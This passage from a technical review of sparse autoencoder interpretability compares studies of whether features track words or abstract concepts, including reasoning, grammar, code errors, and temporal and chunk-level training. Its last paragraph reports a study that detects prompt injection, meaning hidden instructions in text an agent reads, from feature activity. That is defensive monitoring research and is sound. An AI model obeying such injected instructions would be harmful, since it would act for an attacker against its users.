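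Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised a feature's activity above 50% of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if it brought the activity below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid ones of each kind. It then gave a verdict on the feature using all the evidence.

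Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 features from each main run, 248 in all. None passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features from the other eight configurations passed either.

Some of the printed counterexamples are convincing. One feature is active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It was active on texts about coring an apple and finding a suitcase at an airport, but not on reasoning that began with a different phrase. Another feature is active on formal vocabulary for dividing up a task, such as "break down" and "categorize". It was active on a description of a corporate safety manual but not on a plan to "split the big task into smaller bits", even though the plan expresses, in plainer words, the meaning that an abstract label would describe.

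The criterion is strict, though, because three successes in up to 50 attempts of each kind can be a success rate of only 6%. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, Gemini would find three of each kind for about 79% of features. Counterexamples seem to have been more common than that. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and three-quarters needed no more than two, so at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind must have worked for those features. The texts were written to mislead the feature, so the success rate doesn't show how often the feature would be wrong on ordinary text.

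A more serious problem is that several rejected features seem fairly abstract. Gemini described one as detecting first-person planning on any subject. The feature responded to someone working out how to assemble a bookshelf and to someone checking whether car tyres needed air. Gemini counted both as text without reasoning, but both could just as well be simple practical reasoning. Even if they aren't, the feature seems to follow something much broader than a word. It failed as a reasoning feature, but "a person planning their next steps" might be a good label for it.

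Some of the paraphrases have a similar problem. In one original, the writer looks at the numbers in a problem about stickers and decides to subtract. The paraphrase keeps the arithmetic but drops the decision, so a feature for planning should be inactive on it. Testing the planning label would require paraphrases that keep the deliberation but avoid "I need to", "first" and "should".

The experiments are good evidence that the contrast method alone doesn't find features for reasoning, but weaker evidence that the rejected features respond to particular words. A feature can also fail this test because it responds to a style, a sentence structure or a different concept.

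### What a failed feature leaves open

Even if every candidate feature fails the tests, the model may still represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues say this representation could be spread over many features, or stored in a form that no single feature captures. The autoencoder may also have missed it, as their theorem about sparsity suggests.

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), a classifier that read ordinary token-level features predicted most properties of a reasoning step no better than simple statistical guesses. Features from an autoencoder that represents a whole step at once did much better. They predicted a step's length and first token almost perfectly, though neither property has much to do with reasoning.

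Ma and colleagues also amplified three of their top candidate features in Gemma 3 12B to test whether the model would solve problems better. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20% and 10% for the others. On science questions with four options, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6% in the worst case. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the features represent.

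### Features that respond across languages, images and code

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence for abstract features. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature was the most active on average in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. A feature that responded only to the bridge's names in several languages could explain the first result but not the second. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began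 to describe itself as the bridge.

A feature for errors in code comes closer to passing both sides of the test. It was active when a Python function used the misspelt variable "rihgt" but inactive when the same misspelling appeared in directions for a walk, so it was not responding to the misspelling alone. The researchers also tried bugs that had no words in common with the first one, and the feature was active on a division by zero and on an invalid input to a function. It was also active on the misspelt variable in C and Scheme. A stricter test of whether the feature follows the word would use a program that defines the variable as "rihgt" from the start, because the spelling would then be correct.

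This feature also affected what the model wrote. When Templeton and colleagues amplified it on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they pushed it strongly in the negative direction on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

The clearest example is a feature for addition. When researchers defined a function called "bar", the feature was active on that name if the function added two numbers and inactive if it multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" did no addition itself but called another function that did. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model treated a function that multiplies as one that adds, and gave 3 as the result for the inputs 1 and 2.

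A lexical feature and an abstract one can be active in the same sentence. In a prompt that began with John saying "I want to be alone right now" and ended with "John feels", the three most active features included one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases like "want to be". But the two features that did most to make the model prefer "sad" to "happy" were one for a wish to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", before any sad word had appeared. This is only one prompt, but if it is typical, counting features or adding up their activity understates how much the abstract ones affect the output.

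### Why striking examples do not give a rate

Templeton and colleagues didn't draw these features at random. They say they chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others for their straightforward interpretations, and that the four are "not intended to be a representative example". They found the code features by looking for ones active in programs. They mostly searched by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at the most active features, often discarding those that were also active on unrelated prompts.

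This is a sensible way to find out whether abstract features exist, and they clearly do, but it can't show how common they are. About 12 million features in the largest dictionary ever activate, so even a hundred verified abstract features would be fewer than one in 100,000. The true share could be far higher, since nobody has checked the rest. The paper contains one hint that such features may be uncommon, at least for code. Its features for Python syntax also worked for related languages such as Java but not for distant ones such as Haskell, and the error feature was the only concrete example found of a feature that works across distant programming languages.

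Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its label. The error feature responds to many bugs in the examples above, but the researchers suspect that other features cover other kinds of error.

To estimate the share of features that are abstract, researchers would have to draw features at random and apply both checks to each. If the true share were 20%, a sample of 300 would usually give an estimate within about 5 percentage points. Writing good counterexamples for 300 different labels would be harder than drawing the sample.

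### Tests with translations and two scripts

Translation is a good paraphrase check because it changes nearly all the words. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical concepts such as tense, number and gender across 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each concept and language, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations and found the 32 features that most influenced the classifier's answers.

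The sets for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The sets for different concepts overlapped much less, by 13.9% on average, which suggests that most of these features are fairly specific to their concept.

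Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features to see whether the classifiers depended on them. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered average accuracy in Llama to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these lowered it to 64%. So a small number of features common to many languages carried most of the grammatical information the classifiers used. This is strong evidence for abstract grammatical features, but because the researchers selected the features for their influence on the classifiers, it again doesn't show what share of a dictionary such features make up.

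Serbian allows an even cleaner comparison, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. The same words, with the same meaning, become different tokens in each. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, took 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and recorded which features of five Gemma 3 models were active at the end of each one. The last column converts the overlap between two sentences into the share of each one's features that the other also activates, assuming both activate the same number.

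| Sentences compared | Overlap | Share of features in common |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence in both alphabets | 0.58 | 73% |
| A sentence and its paraphrase in one alphabet | 0.54 | 70% |
| A sentence and its paraphrase in the other alphabet | 0.47 | 64% |
| Unrelated sentences in different alphabets | 0.28 | 44% |

Many of the features must therefore respond to something other than the tokens. But the high overlap for unrelated sentences shows that shared meaning doesn't explain all of the overlap. If the sentences end in a full stop, for instance, the last token is the same in both alphabets, and features for full stops will be active in every case. The comparison also uses whole sets of features, so it can't show which ones are abstract.

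In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the overlap was 0.50 for the same sentence and about 0.42 for unrelated ones, a gap of about 0.08. In the largest, with 27 billion, it was 0.65 and 0.21, a gap of 0.44. This difference between model sizes may matter most here, because much of the evidence that dictionaries are full of lexical features comes from GPT-2 small, which has fewer parameters than any of these models. That evidence may overstate the problem for large models.

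### Words with several senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, its meaning differs, as with "space" for the universe and "space" for a gap between teeth. An autoencoder does well if its most active feature at the word is the same in both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning is different.

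Autoencoders at deeper layers were generally better at separating the senses. The standard design scored better overall than two newer ones, JumpReLU and TopK, although their reconstruction was more accurate. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that features distinguish meanings.

The test uses only the most active feature, which may be a lexical one for "space" even if a weaker feature follows the sense. A change of feature also doesn't prove that the features are abstract, because a feature for "space" near "astronauts" would pass, as would one for "space" after "outer". Minegishi and colleagues keep the word and change its meaning, but they don't test whether the feature for the universe sense responds to "cosmos".

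### Tests with new texts and paraphrases

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features respond to new texts that resemble their known examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts that activate a feature, without describing the feature, and had it write ten more. They tested 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B, which were left after filtering a random sample of 10,000.

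Of the 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (1.7%) to a fifth or fewer. Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini is unlikely to be the reason, because people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. A feature can therefore have a high explanation score and still miss most of what it seems to represent, but this was rare.

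This seemingly reassuring result isn't a full paraphrase check, because the new texts could reuse words from the old ones. In the paper's illustration, the original examples and the new texts all contain "watermelon". A lexical feature passes such a test easily. The filtering probably improved the result too, because it removed features that need a long context. Tian and colleagues kept only features that stayed active on at least 90% of their examples after cutting each example down to ten tokens on either side.

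*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a stricter paraphrase check on features for personality traits. A language model rewrote 500 pairs of texts for each trait, keeping the content but substantially changing the wording. The feature for conscientiousness was active on 349 of the rewritten texts that show the trait and only 20 of those that don't. The feature for openness was much less selective, as it was active on 208 texts that show the trait and 113 that don't. These features evidently don't depend on exact phrases, but the rewritten texts may still share typical words such as "organised" or "careful". The check doesn't test whether such words activate the features when nobody in the text has the trait.

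Paraphrase tests can also make an abstract feature look lexical because their results vary with the autoencoder's settings. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They used TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, which keep only the strongest features active. For features active 0.5 to 5% of the time, the share that stayed active was 0.650 in the smallest dictionary and 0.585 in the largest, which also kept more features active. For features active at least half the time, the shares were 0.998 and 0.956, but these are weak evidence about meaning because such features would often be active on an unrelated text too.

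Many of the losses occurred because features were close to the cutoff. In the most crowded setting, features just above the cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A paraphrase may weaken a feature only slightly but still let a competitor replace it. Huang and colleagues add that some of the less common features may really be lexical, in which case they should become inactive when the words change. To separate the two explanations, a paraphrase check should record how much a feature's pre-cutoff score falls, as well as whether the feature stays active.

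## What happens to scores when features are trained to be more abstract

All of these tests examine dictionaries from ordinary training. Researchers have also changed the training, hoping for fewer features that track words and more that track meanings. These changes also test whether the explanation score favours lexical features. If it does, and the new features are more abstract, the dictionary's average score should fall. An unchanged average would not show that the dictionary had changed.

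### Storing each token in a table

The simplest change is the one Dooms and Wilhelm made when they gave an autoencoder a stored vector for each token. They call the result a *tokenized* autoencoder. Its decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D + T(t),$$

where $T(t)$ is the table's vector for the current token $t$. Each vector starts as the activations that the model produces for that token alone, and training then adjusts it. The loss still measures how well $\hat{x}$ matches $x$. But the table already supplies the typical activations for "the", so a feature that responds to every "the" no longer reduces the error much. That leaves the features to represent what the context adds.

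Dooms and Wilhelm's blind ratings of 20 features per autoencoder, mentioned earlier, also covered TopK autoencoders with and without a table.

| Autoencoder | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.3. The gains in complexity are at least four times that, while the 0.2 fall in consistency could easily be due to chance. Of these ratings, consistency is the closest to an explanation score, since both depend on how well a feature's activity fits one pattern. Consistency stayed roughly level in one design and rose in the other, so features can become much more complex without becoming harder for a person to recognise. An automated explainer might still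 miss patterns that a person sees.

Dooms and Wilhelm mention that a mistake left the standard design's table untrained in their comparison of reconstruction errors. If they rated features from the same autoencoder, the table's starting values alone raised complexity from 1.1 to 2.9.

The table also shows how much an interpretability rate depends on what counts as a feature. These autoencoders had 12,288 features, and the table has one entry for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Each entry would score 1, because naming its token describes it perfectly. If the autoencoder's features averaged 0.75, counting the entries as features would raise the average to about 0.95 without any change to the autoencoder.

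### Rewarding features that persist

A topic usually lasts for many tokens, while a part of speech changes from one token to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used this difference to separate the two. They reserved a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features and trained those features to reconstruct as much of the activations as they could on their own, with the full dictionary reconstructing the rest. They also added a term that rewards high-level features for staying similar across neighbouring tokens.

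Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code at a token in text $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ the same part at the token before it, and $s$ their cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ such pairs, the added term is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. It is small when a token's code resembles its neighbour's more than it resembles codes from other texts. The comparison with other texts matters, because a code that never changed would also be similar from token to token.

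To see what the features contained, Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal autoencoder did much better than the alternatives on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. One alternative, a Matryoshka autoencoder, divides its dictionary in the same way but lacks the added term, so the division alone can't explain the gain.

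The explanation scores, however, barely differed between the autoencoders. In Gemma 2 2B, the temporal, Matryoshka and plain autoencoders all averaged 0.83. In Pythia-160M, they averaged 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85 respectively. The scores of individual features had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so whether the gap of 0.04 could be noise depends on how many features went into each average. With 100 features in each average, the gap would be slightly less than two standard errors, and with 1,000 it would be more than five.

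Averaging over the whole dictionary also dilutes any effect the added term has on scores, because the term applies to only a fifth of the features. If those features scored 0.05 lower than before, the average would fall by only 0.01.

A feature that stays active across a passage may not get a useful label. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that were more active on the answers people had rejected in a safety dataset than on those they had preferred. The feature with the largest difference was labelled "varied text concepts". Persistence can also cause scoring errors. In a text that joined unrelated passages, some temporal features stayed active after their passage ended, and a scorer who read only the later passage couldn't predict that.

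### Letting each feature learn how long to persist

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, didn't decide in advance which features should last. Each feature $j$ has a stored state $h_j$, which combines its previous state with its new activity $a_j$ at the current token:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the activations from the stored states, and training sets a separate $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for every feature. A state loses half its strength after one token when $\lambda_j = 0.5$ and after about 69 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.99$. A feature gets a high $\lambda_j$ only if keeping its earlier activity in the state helps to reconstruct later activations.

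Luo and colleagues call features fast if their values are in the lowest half and slow if they are in the highest 1%. In their examples, fast features often respond to letters, fragments of words or grammatical patterns, while slow ones tend to follow broad subjects. Their classifier for identifying the current subject of a text worked nearly as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the subject labels.

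This comes close to a breakdown by kind of feature, which most studies lack. The table gives the average explanation scores, along with both groups' results for temporal autoencoders.

| Study and features scored | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues: plain | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Bhalla and colleagues: temporal | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Luo and colleagues: plain | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Luo and colleagues: temporal | 0.87 | 0.85 |
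| Luo and colleagues: persistent, all | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Luo and colleagues: persistent, fast | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Luo and colleagues: persistent, slow | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The two groups used different scoring procedures, so only scores from the same group are comparable. Both found a drop of 0.04 for the temporal autoencoder in Pythia-160M, which makes the drop less likely to be due to chance.

Within the persistent autoencoder, slow features scored 0.09 and 0.10 lower than fast ones, as one would expect if the score favours lexical features. But the gap may be largely because Luo and colleagues tested descriptions against the new activity $a_j$, whereas the information about the subject is in the stored state $h_j$. Slow features receive new activity unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions. A scorer might be able to use a description such as "European history" to identify the relevant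 passages, but not the particular commas where new activity occurs. Luo and colleagues point to this mismatch between persistent features and a test of individual tokens. Scoring the stored state would show how much of the gap remains.

The scores don't fall steadily with persistence, either. If the averages in the table are representative, the features between the fast and slow groups must average about 0.79 in Pythia-160M, less than the slow group's 0.84. In Gemma 2 2B they must average about 0.81, slightly more than the slow group.

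The gap does not show up in the overall average, whatever its cause, because the slow group has only about 160 of the 16,384 features. If all of them scored 0, the dictionary's average would fall by less than 0.01.

### Encoding a whole passage at once

Temporal and persistent autoencoders still have to reconstruct each token's activations. *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) removes that requirement. Its autoencoders average the activations over a passage, or chunk, before selecting features, but differ in what they have to reconstruct.

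Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations of two neighbouring passages from one document, and let $\hat{x}(\mu)$ be the autoencoder's output for the input $\mu$. *Mean-Chunk* reconstructs the passage it was given, while *Cross-Chunk* predicts its neighbour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{x}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\Big).$$

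The language model reads the two passages separately, so $B$ cannot affect $\mu_A$. The exact wording of $A$ helps little in predicting $B$, but a shared subject does help. A third version, *Joint-Chunk*, does both tasks. All versions, and the plain and temporal autoencoders used for comparison, have 65,536 features and use the same layer of the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

To measure abstractness directly, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, a language model judged ten passages, all from different documents, on which the feature was strongly active. The model was not told which type of autoencoder the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if a single concept or function fitted at least six of the ten passages. It did not count if a surface rule, such as a particular token, a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation mark, was enough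 to explain the pattern.

By this standard, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for the plain autoencoder. Sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, too small to explain this difference in the judge's ratings. The temporal autoencoder had 16.8%, about the same as the plain one. A dictionary can apparently make topics easier to read out without containing more features for them, perhaps because a few of its features carry the information more reliably.

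The criterion counts a feature as high-level even if its concept doesn't fit four of its ten strong examples, so a high-level feature may not have a clear concept. But the rule about names could exclude Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, because most of the texts that activate it probably name the bridge. The judge also reads whole passages, so it could mistake a feature that tracks the word "mortgage" for one about home loans.

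### Backtracking without "wait"

A harder test is whether the new features work when the usual words are missing. *Beyond Token Scale* tested this on five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle or learning something new). A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. The researchers used 400 to choose one feature from each dictionary and kept 100 for the test. They set each feature's cutoff so that the feature would flag at most 5% of ordinary documents. The language model then rewrote every test passage twice, once keeping the reasoning but removing the usual words (the paraphrase check) and once keeping the words but removing the reasoning (the word check).

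Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages that lacked the usual words. The features from the plain and temporal autoencoders detected under 5%, no better than their permitted false-alarm rate.

The test was harder for the token-level autoencoders, however. The rewriting removed the words that had most activated their chosen features, and the texts without reasoning had to include such words. There was no equivalent step for words that Mean-Chunk's feature might depend on, such as "instead" or "return". The researchers describe the test as anchored to the token-level baselines and defend it on the practical grounds that someone searching for reasoning also wants the passages that lack the obvious words. That is a good reason to want such a detector, but to show that Mean-Chunk's feature follows the reasoning itself, the rewriting would also have to target the words that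 most activate that feature.

The results across all five kinds of reasoning are less dramatic. The paper averages two rates: the share of passages detected without the usual words, and the share correctly rejected when only those words remain. A feature that is never active scores 50%, because it rejects everything. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%, the plain autoencoder scored 47%, and the temporal one scored 26%. So the passage-level features did only slightly better than a feature that is never active, and the token-level ones did worse because they responded to the leftover words.

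Some of the advantage may also come from averaging rather than training. When the researchers averaged the plain autoencoder's activity over 128-token passages, its backtracking feature correctly rejected more of the texts that had only the words (up 24 percentage points) but detected fewer of the original backtracking passages (down 31 points). Averaging alone therefore isn't a substitute for the new training.

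### Does a score for passages favour features for passages?

*Beyond Token Scale* also reports that Cross-Chunk's descriptions scored better than those of the token-level autoencoders. The paper used its own passage-level score, for which the explainer describes a topic, style or purpose instead of a trigger token, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that scores penalise abstract features.

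That instruction rules out the best description of a lexical feature. Suppose a feature is active on the word "papers", and its four active test passages are about two scientific studies, a newspaper and a divorce. The explainer might give the description "academic research", which fits two of the four active passages. If it fits none of the four inactive ones, it scores 0.67 by the paper's formula, whereas "the word *papers*" would have scored 1. The instruction would not lower the score of a feature that does track academic research.

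The test probably favours passage-level features, much as fuzzing may favour lexical ones. A rise in this score is weak evidence that the new features are clearer, and the slow features' lower score is weak evidence that they are less clear, because each result is in the direction that the test's format favours. Scoring every dictionary with both a token test and a passage test would separate how clear the features are from how well they suit the test.

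A related autoencoder has produced opposite rankings on two tests. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained it on activations averaged over a whole conversational turn, meaning one user message or one assistant reply. The loss is the ordinary reconstruction error. The work came out of a fellowship at Anthropic, whose summary calls many ordinary features "boring" because they track syntax or particular tokens rather than the behaviour that matters for safety.

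In the first test, a language model read descriptions of the features active in a turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. It picked correctly 95.0% of the time with an ordinary autoencoder's features, selected by their strongest activity in the turn, but only 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. In the second test, the model compared two lists of descriptions with a summary of the turn's content, form, tone and purpose, and chose the more complete list. It chose the list from the turn-averaged features 79.7% of the time.

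Both results make sense. The nine wrong answers in the first test were random turns, so one unusual word was often enough to find the right one, just as "stop" is enough to pass a detection test with random negatives. The second test used a summary made up of high-level properties, which suits high-level features. One of the paper's chosen examples is a reply that gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary features covered digits and arithmetic, which helps to find the text, while the turn-averaged ones included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", which helps a reader understand what went wrong in it.

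These tests evaluate lists of many features together, so they don't give an explanation score for any single feature. But they show that we can't say which features have better descriptions without specifying what the descriptions are for.

### Do higher scores predict better steering?

One possible use of a feature is *steering*, which means adding its direction to the model's activations to push the model's writing towards the feature's concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with higher explanation scores are better for steering. They used 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A judge rated the text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

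They compared the autoencoders in pairs and calculated Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with about 50 active features per token ($\tau = 0.54$), and absent or slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

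Even this modest link may partly reflect the quality of the feature descriptions. Both scores depend on the description, since the judge checks whether steering produces the concept the description names. A wrong description therefore lowers both scores, however good the feature is.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about the next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, though these are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanished after this selection, with a $\tau$ of −0.07. But that figure relates explanation scores to the percentage *gain* in steering, not to the steering score after selection. If every autoencoder's steering score had exactly doubled, the gain would be unrelated to interpretability, but the original correlation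 of 0.298 would be unchanged. The result shows that explanation scores don't predict which autoencoders benefit from selection, but they may still predict which ones steer best afterwards.

The study didn't sort features by kind, but the new training methods offer some hints. Bhalla and colleagues found identical explanation scores of 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B, but across 30 concepts, high-level temporal features combined successful steering with coherent text better than Matryoshka features did. Under strong steering, the Matryoshka features often made the model repeat the same characters, while the temporal ones still changed the subject of the text. Mean-Chunk also had the highest steering score in *Beyond Token Scale*. Both results suggest that features for longer stretches of text are better suited to steering, which usually applies a feature at every token.

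Lower-scoring features were more useful in one test of monitoring. Luo and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that an AI agent will read. They ran Gemma 2 2B on records of agents at work and trained a classifier to recognise an injection from the features' activity at the end of the untrusted text. They then applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders gave the strongest signal at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance. Slow features, which had the lowest explanation scores for this model, kept the signal longer. The classifier didn't use descriptions of the features, so their low explanation scores didn't affect it.
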